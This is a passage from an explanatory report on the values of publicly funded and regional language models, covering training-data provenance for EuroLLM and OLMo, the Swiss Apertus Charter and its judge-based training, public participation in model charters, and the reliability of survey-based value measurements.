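| EuroLLM-1.7B | OpenHermes-2.5, written mostly by OpenAI's GPT-4 | Example conversations for SFT |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | Aya, written partly by volunteers around the world | Example conversations for SFT |
| EuroLLM-9B | People and language models | 1.95 million examples for SFT, filtered with a reward model |
| EuroLLM-22B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics answers for pretraining |
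| EuroLLM-22B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B | Scores deciding which of those answers to keep |
| EuroLLM-22B | Google's Gemma2-9B | Multiple-choice versions of the questions |

The mathematics is the least worrying entry. It contains no opinions, so it could pass on a leaning only through hidden signals or habits of answering, and Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests a small effect at most. EuroLLM-22B's developers also used only about 1.7 million of these samples, which would make up 0.04 percent of the model's 4 trillion training tokens if each had 1,000 tokens.

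OpenHermes matters more because the developers used it to train the first EuroLLM to converse, the stage at which Bhatia and colleagues saw stances change most. For the 9-billion-parameter version, the developers covered languages with few human-written examples by having a model write an instruction based on a document and then answer it. Training in the smaller European languages, whose speakers might gain most from a model of their own, may therefore depend most on another model's writing. The reward model used as a filter could add its own leaning, if Christian and colleagues' results apply to it.

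OLMo 3's post-training data also includes text written by models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning, and preference pairs built with a method called Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer, labeled as preferred, with a weaker model's. The two answers differ mainly in quality, so the pairs may do little to change the model's stances, but the replies in the synthetic examples could change them more.

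Ceron and colleagues measured the political content of this data for the version of OLMo 3 that answers without lengthy reasoning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in the preference data, compared with 1.77 to 1 in the pretraining text. Model-written replies could explain the greater imbalance in the fine-tuning data, but so could the choice of topics or the people who wrote the human examples. Ceron and colleagues did not separate these possible causes.

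SEA-LION, a Singaporean series, is now built on large companies' models, so it starts with those models' leanings no matter who writes the fine-tuning data. Salamandra, from Spain's ALIA project, was pretrained from scratch like EuroLLM, so its instruction data is the first place to look for leanings inherited from other models. Apertus has a different outside influence, because an Alibaba model interprets its Swiss charter during training.

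These records show that developers used the large companies' models, but not that those models' values passed on. Nobody appears to have measured whether data from GPT-4 or Qwen moved EuroLLM's opinions towards those models' own. The experiments make such a transfer plausible, especially for conversational replies, but for these particular models it is an inference.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of the EuroLLM base model on the same prompts, one with replies written by GPT-4, one with replies by Qwen and one with replies by paid European writers, then compare the copies on contested questions. The writers would probably cost more than the computing.

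## Who decides the values of a publicly funded model?

A team with its own base model and training data still has to decide how the model should answer questions about migration or religion. Hernández-Cano and colleagues documented this decision unusually fully for Apertus. They published the charter they trained the model towards, the instructions they gave to the models that graded its answers, and a survey of what Swiss residents thought of the charter's principles.

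### What the Swiss AI Charter says

The Charter, dated August 2025, fills a little over two pages and has eleven articles of three to nine clauses each. Most would suit any assistant: the model should answer accurately, refuse harmful requests, and send people with legal or medical problems to a professional. Some are recognizably Swiss. Under Article 7, the model should build consensus, prefer local and decentralized solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Under Article 3, it should avoid taking sides too soon and not favour one culture over another.

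The Charter has no clause on whether a grown child should defer to parents or whether the state should reduce inequality. A model that followed it would mostly set out several views and explain the trade-offs. But the Charter's preference for gradual, local change is a political leaning, and it suits some Swiss parties better than others. The Charter also tells the model to distinguish defending fundamental rights from taking partisan positions, but it doesn't specify which category abortion, for example, would fall into.

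The Apertus team wrote the Charter, drawing on what it regarded as Switzerland's constitutional values: neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. The team said it would later open the Charter to wider participation. In May 2026, slides by the project's co-lead still described it as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave" (Schlag, 2026, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*). The project has since given it a name that better reflects who wrote it, the Apertus Charter (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*).

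### How the Charter reaches the model

The first version of Apertus learned to converse from about 4.2 million example replies. Only 226 of them came from the Charter, while about 299,000 came from WildChat, the collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, training on WildChat made other models more neutral on immigration. So Apertus may have learned some of its reticence from an American company's chatbots before the Charter had much effect.

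The Charter matters more in the next stage, when training rewards some answers over others. The team first separated ideologically sensitive prompts from the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rated each prompt's sensitivity from 0 to 3, and the team turned the ratings into a yes-or-no label. In the instructions, "What is 847 × 293?" is an example of a 0, and a question about whether parents may withdraw their children from certain lessons is a 3. The labels matched those of volunteers from the two universities 73 percent of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52 percent of the items, so part of the error reflects disagreement about what counts as ideological. Adding prompts from two other collections brought the sensitive group to 72,698, or 16 percent of the total.

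A prompt's label determines which model grades the answers. For ordinary prompts, the team used an existing reward model built on Meta's Llama and trained on 26 million comparisons. A political question mislabeled as technical therefore goes to the kind of reward model in which Christian and colleagues found leanings inherited from the base model. The instructions list the causes of inflation as an example of a minimally sensitive topic, though economists of different schools would explain them differently.

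For the sensitive prompts, five models from Meta and Alibaba generated candidate answers, and Apertus generated ten more. The outside models used personas from a collection of 200,000 or one based on the Charter. This was a good choice because it made the answers more likely to reflect different values.

Qwen3-32B then read the whole Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9, without explaining itself. The team used the average rating weighted by the model's own probabilities:

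score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9).

If the judge gives a 7 a probability of 0.5, an 8 a probability of 0.3 and a 9 a probability of 0.2, the answer scores 7.7. The judge also compared the five best answers in pairs. The training method, QRPO, turns each score into a rank among Apertus's own ten answers. An answer that scores at least as well as eight of them gets a reward of 0.8, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

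To test the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B spoil good answers step by step, adding false facts, contradictions and typing errors, and checked whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge can detect a bad answer, but not that its scores reflect neutrality or subsidiarity as a Swiss reader would understand them. Having supporters of different Swiss parties grade the same answers would have been a better test. The same Alibaba model sorted the prompts, wrote some of the answers, judged them and made the spoiled versions, so the checks would probably have missed any political leaning of its own. Schlag's slides refer to "a diversity" of open-weight judges and say that training used no direct human feedback, but the technical report lists only Qwen3-32B as the Charter's judge for the first version.

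The Charter is also summarized in the recommended system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before each conversation. This prompt tells the model to emphasize consensus-building and federalism, but anyone who runs Apertus can replace it.

The team had also collected about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss text, including court decisions and parliamentary debates, but left it out of pretraining to keep the process "as neutral as possible". Any distinctively Swiss values in the model therefore depend mostly on the later training stages, where Chinese and American models did much of the writing and grading.

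### What Swiss residents agreed to

Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 Swiss residents through the online panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each respondent read the Charter's eleven articles in random order and rated whether AI chatbots should follow them, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Among non-neutral answers, agreement ranged from 92.6 percent for the article on professional advice to 99.4 percent for those on response quality and sound reasoning. The report gives an average of 97.3 percent, though its eleven figures average 96.4. It concludes that the Charter "captures shared Swiss values".

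The small sample hardly matters when agreement is so high. A result of 96 percent from 140 randomly chosen people would be accurate to within about three points. How the team recruited respondents matters more, because people who join online panels or university studies may differ from other residents in age, education and trust in technology.

The questions were easy to agree with, which is a larger problem than the sample. Few people object to accurate answers or to protecting children. Respondents judged each article as a whole, so someone who liked most of Article 7 but disliked its preference for gradual change could not say so. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can show that the principles are popular but not that they are distinctively Swiss. Germans or Canadians might have agreed just as strongly.

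In a second task, reported in an appendix, respondents ranked the articles by importance. The article on knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and preventing harm and human control also ranked high. Collective decision-making, long-term thinking and resolving value conflicts ranked low, so the article with the most distinctively Swiss content was among those respondents considered least important. The judge's instructions contained the full Charter without weights, so this ranking did not directly affect the scores.

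The survey is reasonable evidence that the Charter would not offend many Swiss residents, but very weak evidence that they chose it, because they saw a finished text and had no alternative. A questionnaire in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) comes closer to offering a choice. Respondents see two sets of principles and say which they prefer for their own use and, separately, for governing AI behaviour in the United States. A Swiss version could compare the Charter with a large company's principles, or compare two charters that differ on gradual change.

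### Charters written elsewhere

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, adopted an ethical charter in 2022. Its members wrote it for themselves, and it lists values such as inclusivity, openness, multilingualism and reproducibility. The charter guided their work and informed BLOOM's licence, which forbids certain harmful uses. Nobody trained BLOOM to follow the charter, so it affected the model's answers only indirectly, for example through the choice of languages.

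Anthropic, by contrast, uses its document in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Its authors are mostly company staff but include "several Claude models", and outside reviewers commented on the text. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind from a company but argues that it has structural defects. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) objects to the word "constitution", arguing that constitutional language can obscure who holds the power to shape the model and who answers for it.

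Their objection also applies to the first Swiss document, which carried a country's name although a research team wrote it. But the researchers work for public universities, and they published the judge's instructions and the training data along with the Charter. Critics can see how the principles became scores, and a rival team can repeat the process with different principles.

Anthropic has also tried giving the public a larger role. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), about 1,000 people contributed through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and researchers reduced their suggestions to 75 principles. About half overlapped with the company's own, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public version did as well on performance tests as one trained on the company's principles and was less biased. All the participants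 were American, but a national project could easily run the same exercise with its own residents, which would give them much more influence than rating a finished text.

Asking people to rate a model's replies is a less reliable way to learn their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons people gave for preferring one reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. A government that collected millions of such ratings would learn mostly which replies its citizens found helpful.

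### Do a company's principles have a nationality?

People who write a charter may mistake their own principles for universal ones. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with those of people in up to 90 countries, choosing questions on which countries differ most. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the average answers in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those in Libya (0.28). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77.

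On most questions, Claude's position was more extreme than any country's average. In a second format, Claude gave advice on everyday problems, such as how a father from a traditional family should respond when his son says he is gay. When the message began by naming one of 12 countries, Claude changed its tone but kept the same position.

This study tested Claude under the company's older principles, before the 2026 constitution. It also can't separate the effect of the principles from that of the training text, because it didn't compare versions of Claude trained on different principles. But it complicates the case for European models, because if an American company's default answers are already closer to German opinion than to American opinion, a German model that reflects its own public might give similar answers. On these questions, countries like Pakistan, Myanmar and Libya would gain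 the most from a model of their own.

### Whose values gain when a state pays?

The builders of a publicly funded model usually decide its values. In Switzerland, the builders were university researchers. In South Korea, they were mostly large companies, and the government's scoring left them free to decide how their models would answer contested questions. In Britain, Matt Clifford's plan for national champions would also give companies this influence.

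The public has more often supplied data for these models than made decisions about them. Contributors across Latin America provided regional text for Latam-GPT, and India's Bhashini language programme invites people to donate translations and voice recordings. These contributions can improve a model's knowledge and fluency, but they don't give people a say in how it answers questions about caste or abortion.

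Governments can also direct a model's content, and some have done so without paying for its training. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A 2024 technical standard called for developers to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and for the model to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The model was to refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, which included questions about China's political system and history, so the aim was to get acceptable answers on those subjects as well as to prevent forbidden ones.

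In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. It covers only government purchases, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else. But officials still have to decide which answers are neutral, and a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions has a reason to give everyone the version those officials accept.

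The EU makes respect for "Union values" a condition of using the computing itself, but this requirement is much vaguer than the Chinese rules and leaves developers more freedom. Still, a university team that needs a new allocation every year has more reason than a profitable company to keep its model from giving answers that would embarrass a minister. Nothing in the published account of Apertus suggests that officials influenced its Charter.

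State control and public funding are separate matters. A government can dictate a model's answers by law without funding it, and it can also fund a model and leave the researchers alone. The worst outcome for diversity of values would be a subsidy that replaced the judgments of several competing companies with those of one ministry.

### Giving the public some power

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a procedure for writing the charters of sovereign models, with Denmark as the example. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues expect that a national model without its own charter will at best adopt the norms of the large companies. Under their proposal, citizens can keep amending the charter, and a committee of developers and citizens has the authority to decide.

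Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" ranks procedures by how much power citizens get. At the bottom, officials stage participation to approve decisions they have already made. In the middle, they inform or consult people without having to act on the results, which Arnstein called tokenism. Near the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. The Apertus survey belongs in the middle at best. The online suggestions that Beltoft and colleagues recommend would also belong in the middle, which is why they want citizens on the committee as well.

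Their most useful idea is a way to record disagreement. The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement over it survived informed discussion, divided identifiable groups rather than scattered individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. For each contested provision, the charter would contain a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing. The same committee would draft them all so that the minority's text isn't worse written. Readers could see whether one group kept losing. A developer could have the model present all the versions, or offer a minority version as a setting.

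For the Swiss Charter, this might mean adding a version that favours faster reform alongside the current one, which prefers gradual change. The Apertus judge would then have to score each answer under both versions, and the team would have to decide how to combine the results into the single score that each answer needs.

Beltoft and colleagues tested their procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens chosen by lot. Some citizens were hostile, meaning they tried to insert harmful provisions. A run counted as a success if at least 90 percent of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95 percent of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55 percent of citizens were hostile. When developers held three-quarters of the committee seats, the charter stayed almost free of harmful provisions no matter how many citizens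 were hostile.

The simulation assumes that developers are honest and that every provision is objectively harmful or harmless, which removes the hardest part of the problem. When a state funds a model, a main worry is that a ministry or a national champion will control the committee, and extra seats for developers would make that easier. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that these seats reduce citizens' power and that "participation washing", in which developers collect the public's views and ignore them, is hard to prevent through design.

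Publishing everything may be a more dependable safeguard, because it works even if the committee fails. If a government skews a fully open model towards its own views, outsiders can find the change in the training data and release another version.

### One model for a whole country

Even a fair procedure would have to combine the views of people who disagree. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral questions from the European Social Survey, and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. None of the models came from a public programme. For each question, the agreement between a person and a model was

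1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options.

If a person chose 2 on a five-point scale and the model chose 4, their agreement was 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Each person's score for a model was their average agreement across the questions.

Country of residence alone explained 7.3 to 27.8 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was about as much as, or more than, 15 personal characteristics such as education, income and religion explained together. Country and these characteristics combined explained at most 42.8 percent, so more than half of the variation was among people who lived in the same country and had similar backgrounds. On a narrower set of 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models.

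These percentages measure distance from a commercial model, so they are only an indirect guide to how much people in the same country disagree. Two Swedes can be equally far from GPT-5.5 in opposite directions. Some of the unexplained variation is also presumably noise, as in any short questionnaire.

The study gives some support to national models. Swedes agreed with the commercial models most and Bulgarians least, and the gap between them (0.09) was wider than the gap between any two groups defined by a single personal characteristic. It barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of ages, incomes and other traits. But richer and better-educated people were also closer to the models, and Protestants were closer than Muslims by 0.05. If professors in Sofia chose the values of a Bulgarian model, it might agree more with the average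 Bulgarian but still leave poorer or Muslim Bulgarians as far behind other Bulgarians as before.

Yao and colleagues found similar evidence in Asia with Re³Culture, a dataset they built from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard questionnaire about basic values, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The samples don't exactly match the national populations, and small groups differ partly by chance. However, demographic groups differed from their culture's full sample more than randomly chosen subsets did, so chance doesn't explain all of the difference. A single model for each country can therefore represent that country's values only roughly.

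Yao and colleagues also had participants answer twice, once for themselves and once with what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Language models playing members of a culture usually came closer to these perceived expectations than to people's own views. They also matched adults under 45 better than older adults and, in Singapore, the larger ethnic groups better than smaller ones such as Eurasians. A charter drawn from national traditions could easily have the same bias. The Swiss team began with consensus and federalism, which many people would name if asked what Switzerland stands for, but Swiss residents ranking the principles for themselves put collective decision-making near the bottom.

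## How are a model's values measured, and how reliable are the results?

A charter only states what a model's values are meant to be, so someone has to check the model's answers. Researchers mostly do this with survey questions written for people, or with new questions that imitate them. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two terms from psychological testing that help in judging the results. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, whoever runs it, and valid if it measures what its designers intended. Tests of models' values have problems with both reliability and validity.

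### The main instruments

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in about 120 countries about religion, family, politics and work. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used answers to ten of its questions, such as how important God is in a person's life, to make a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and shows how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation.

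Researchers can put a model on the same map. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) asked each model the ten questions 100 times, using ten different introductory prompts, and processed the answers as if they came from a country. The resulting point is easy to picture, but two models can land on the same spot with different answers. The researchers also had to tell the models not to abstain, so the models gave some answers they would normally have declined to give.

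In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) presented GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions they assembled at Anthropic. Of these, 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and the rest from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave to each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 percent, while 41 percent of people in the United States and 83 percent in Russia chose it.

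A third kind of test describes a situation and offers two legitimate courses of action. The score is the share of situations in which the model picks the option that reflects, for example, personal autonomy rather than obedience. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such scores are stable by giving 225 scenarios to 20 models.

### Turning answers into a score

Durmus and colleagues measure how alike two sets of answers are with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let p and q be the shares that two groups give to each option, and let m be the average of p and q for that option. Then

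distance = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

similarity = 1 − distance,

where Σ means adding up over all the options. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and groups that never choose the same option have a similarity of 0.

Agarwal and colleagues use this to calculate which of two countries a model resembles more. Their Cultural Alignment Differential (CAD) is

CAD = similarity(model, India) − similarity(model, United States).

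A positive number means that the model is closer to Indian opinion. The size of the number is hard to interpret, because a model can't lean far towards either country on a question where Indians and Americans mostly agree. The normalized version therefore divides by the distance between the two countries:

nCAD = CAD / (1 − similarity(India, United States)).

It runs from −1 (as American as possible) to +1 (as Indian as possible).

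One of the questions was whether military rule would be a good way of governing the country. The table gives, in percent, the answers of Indians, Americans and Sarvam-M, a model from the Indian company Sarvam. It leaves out people who refused to answer and counts the model's figures of "less than 1 percent" as 0.5.

| Answer | India | United States | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 21 | 64 | 98 |
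| Somewhat bad | 14 | 19 | 1 |
| Somewhat good | 28 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Very good | 37 | 4 | 0.5 |

For Sarvam-M and India, the two sums in the formula come to 0.627 and 0.446. Half their total is 0.536, its square root is 0.73, and the similarity is therefore about 0.27. The same steps give 0.60 for Sarvam-M and the United States, and 0.54 for India and the United States. So

CAD = 0.27 − 0.60 = −0.33

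nCAD = −0.33 / 0.46 = −0.71.

On this question, the model's lean towards American opinion is 71 percent of the maximum possible. Leaving out refusals matters somewhat, because 19 percent of the Indians surveyed refused to answer, and their views may differ from those of the Indians who did.

The measure can also make random answers look distinctly Indian. On the same figures, a model that picked among the four answers at random would have a similarity of 0.85 to India and 0.63 to the United States, because Indian opinion is spread fairly evenly across the answers. Its nCAD would be about +0.48.

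The other weakness affects models that give the same answer almost every time. Suppose a model said "very good", the most common Indian answer, 98 percent of the time. Its similarity to India would be only about 0.40, lower than the Americans' 0.54, because its answers would be far more uniform than any population's. A low similarity to a country can therefore reflect how uniform a model's answers are rather than a difference in values. The CAD handles this case better because it would be about +0.30, which has the correct sign.

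Agarwal and colleagues reduced noise by averaging over 94 questions and putting the answer options in up to 24 different orders. They kept only questions on which India and the United States had a similarity of 0.6 or less. This is a sensible way to tell the two countries apart, but it means the average describes the topics on which they disagree most rather than Indian opinion as a whole.

It is also debatable whether a model should match a population's spread of answers. An assistant that told 37 percent of its users that military rule was very good would match the Indian respondents, but few developers would want to release it. Durmus and colleagues said they were measuring whose opinions a model resembled, without prescribing whose it should express.

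### How much the wording matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether survey results change with details of format that shouldn't matter. They put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Two researchers using different formats could easily have placed the same model near different countries.

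Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries using two scales. On the first, each of the four options favoured one side or the other, and GPT-4o again ranked the countries. The second added a fifth option, "no preference", which GPT-4o chose every time.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format produces the ranking. That may go too far, because a model can learn to give neutral answers in training and still lean one way when a task forces it to choose. But the ranking clearly doesn't describe what GPT-4o says when it is free to treat lives equally, and reporting only the forced choices would mislead most readers.

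Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also produce a stereotype instead of that public's actual views. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent and "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent. Among Russians, about 31 percent chose the first answer and 42 percent chose the second. Asking questions in Russian without naming a country had little effect, and the model's answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

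*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a different distortion, in which the models' scores for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose people also score near the middle will therefore seem well represented, even though the models barely distinguish it from other countries.

Some of these problems come from using questionnaires designed for people. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so their answers to the two kinds of item were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82). The models tended to agree with both, so their answers were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). If all the statements in a questionnaire point the same way, a tendency to agree will look like a strongly held value.

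### Stable ranks, unstable scores

Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval to find out what does stay the same. It uses two axes from Inglehart and Welzel's work. One runs from obedient to emancipative values (autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice), and the other from sacred to secular values. The scenarios cover seven topics, such as family, work and science. In each scenario, the model advises someone, acts as a person's agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's behaviour.

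The models' scores varied a lot with the type of scenario. Averaged over all 20 models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 57 percent when the models acted as agents and 80 percent when they judged other people's behaviour. It was 55 percent for science scenarios and 76 percent for family ones. Calling a model "70 percent emancipative" therefore means little without describing the scenarios.

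The models' ranking was steadier. The table gives the average correlation between rankings under different conditions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each role and topic has its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models could not reach 1 for role or topic. The figure in brackets is the highest value that Didenko and colleagues would expect from such models. Temperature is a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words.

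| What changed | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| Language, English or Russian | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Topic | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

All of these correlations are higher than chance would produce, but the rankings are stable only at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. Depending on the role, T-Lite, a Russian model, ranked from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranked from 4th to 18th on the secular one. Roles also affected some models' scores more than others. DeepSeek v3.2's emancipative score varied by 7 percentage points across the four roles, while the score of GigaChat 2 Max, another Russian model, varied by 46.

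The stability could partly reflect the order of the options rather than the models' values. Didenko and colleagues always showed the two options in the same order, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role, topic and language, which would keep its rank stable. They say a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but they didn't record how large the pilot was. The main experiment also used only one prompt template, so Khan and colleagues' objection about wording still applies.

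Nobody has given GYROval's scenarios to people in India, Switzerland or anywhere else, so it has no human baseline for comparing a model's values with a country's. Its scores can support a claim that one model is more secular than another, but not that a model is as secular as the Swiss. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts reviewed them, so it is unclear whether people from different cultures would see both options as equally legitimate.

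### Looking for values inside the model

Didenko and colleagues looked inside four open-weight models for a measure of values that didn't depend on wording. As a model processes a scenario, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each of the two kinds of choice and subtracted one average from the other. They treated the result, called a direction, as the model's internal marker of the value.

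If related models shared such directions, researchers could compare their values without asking them questions. Three of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the Russian models T-Lite and A-vibe, had the same internal dimensions. Across the three pairs and two axes, five of the six cosine similarities were between −0.02 and 0.03, about what two random directions would give. The sixth, between T-Lite and A-vibe on the sacred–secular axis, was clearly above chance at 0.30, possibly because the two models share a base model.

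Google's Gemma, which has a different architecture, seemed more similar to the other three models, with similarity scores from −0.43 to 0.78. But to compare it, the researchers had to compress the activations and rotate them to fit, which can create similarity when there are few scenarios. So they found no evidence that models with the same architecture share value directions more than unrelated models do.

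These low similarities don't show that the models hold different values, since two models can represent the same distinction in different ways. There was also some evidence of similarity, as inserting T-Lite's sacred–secular direction into Qwen3 changed Qwen3's choice in all nine scenarios on which the two had disagreed. The reverse transfer worked in one of nine. Nine scenarios are too few to support a conclusion, and for now researchers have to compare models' values by comparing their answers.

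### Do abstract answers predict concrete ones?

Even for people, general values are a poor guide to particular decisions. Yao and colleagues also asked the participants in their Asian study to rank the values that mattered in specific situations. They used each person's answers to a questionnaire on basic values to predict which of two values that person would put first. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

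Participants' priorities varied by topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but less in questions about personal life choices (0.12 against 0.36). A language model sorted the participants' own descriptions into these categories, which probably added some error and lowered the 53 percent figure. Still, a developer who matched a model to a country's questionnaire results would have little reason to expect it to give the advice that people in that country would give about a divorce or a job offer.

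Two people can also reach the same answer for different reasons. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant in Singapore cared about accuracy, and the one in China cared about public safety and social order. A multiple-choice test would record the same answer for both, although they might disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

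Models show a similar gap. Didenko and colleagues describe STONIC, a project that compared 14 models' questionnaire answers with the values they expressed when completing a situation in their own words. The median correlation was 0.04, or practically none. Kovač and colleagues found a correlation below 0.3 between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task.

One way to measure a model's values is to score the advice it gives users. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a conflict between a career and parents' wishes. The prompts covered users from ten countries in seven languages. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). The advice averaged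 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points.

The dilemmas are much closer to ordinary use than survey questions are, but the comparison with people is weak because each dilemma is matched to only one World Values Survey question. The arranged marriage dilemma is matched to a question about divorce, and people can easily accept divorce and still want their parents to choose their spouse. By this measure, the Japanese, at 4.07, are more individualist than Americans, at 3.52. Jeripity Venkata found that the models' advice to Japanese users was less individualist than the survey figure and took this as a sign that the models had learned an outdated stereotype, but it could equally be a sign that the measure is wrong.

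The two rating models also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. The differences between the advising models are more reliable than the gap between models and people, because the same raters scored all three models on the same dilemmas. Claude and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average gap (0.89 and 0.92), and Gemini's was about half as large (0.46).

### Which comparisons are safe?

The safest way to judge whether a publicly funded model has different values is to compare it with another model on the same questions, such as the model it was built on or a large company's model of similar ability. Researchers should word each question in several ways, show the options in every order and include a "no preference" answer in some versions. A gap between the two models is probably real if it is larger than the shifts that rewording causes in either model and appears in the same direction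 on a second test.

Test results should include the score that random answers would get, and a test needs enough questions to detect small differences. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points typically takes about 1,000 questions, more than four times as many as GYROval has.

A model's position on the cultural map is much less informative by itself, and so is any result from a single prompt. Researchers can't put scores from different tests on one scale, because the theories behind the tests divide values differently. They also can't assume that a model that matches a country on a few topics will match it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on one or two cultural dimensions and found that the groups barely resembled those based on all six. This was true of both the human survey data and the models' answers.

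There are so many test formats that a developer or critic could find one that gives almost any result they want. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their questions and analysis in advance, as many social scientists do, and invite others to try to overturn the findings. These steps would be especially useful for a national model, because its sponsors have already told the public what its values are.

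## Do regional and publicly backed models show different values?

A new model widens the range of available values only if it differs from the large companies' models more than they differ from each other. The baseline for judging a Swiss or Indian model is therefore how much, say, OpenAI's models differ from DeepSeek's.

### How far the large companies' models differ

In July 2026, The Economist put the World Values Survey's questions to 25 frontier models and placed them on the survey's map, which has one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression values. Most landed on the self-expression side, far from most countries' populations. The models were quite spread out, but they didn't group by country of origin. OpenAI's GPT-4o was almost in the same place as DeepSeek's R1, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was close to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, although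 each pair has one American and one Chinese model. Yet R1 and a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. xAI's Grok stood alone on the traditional side.

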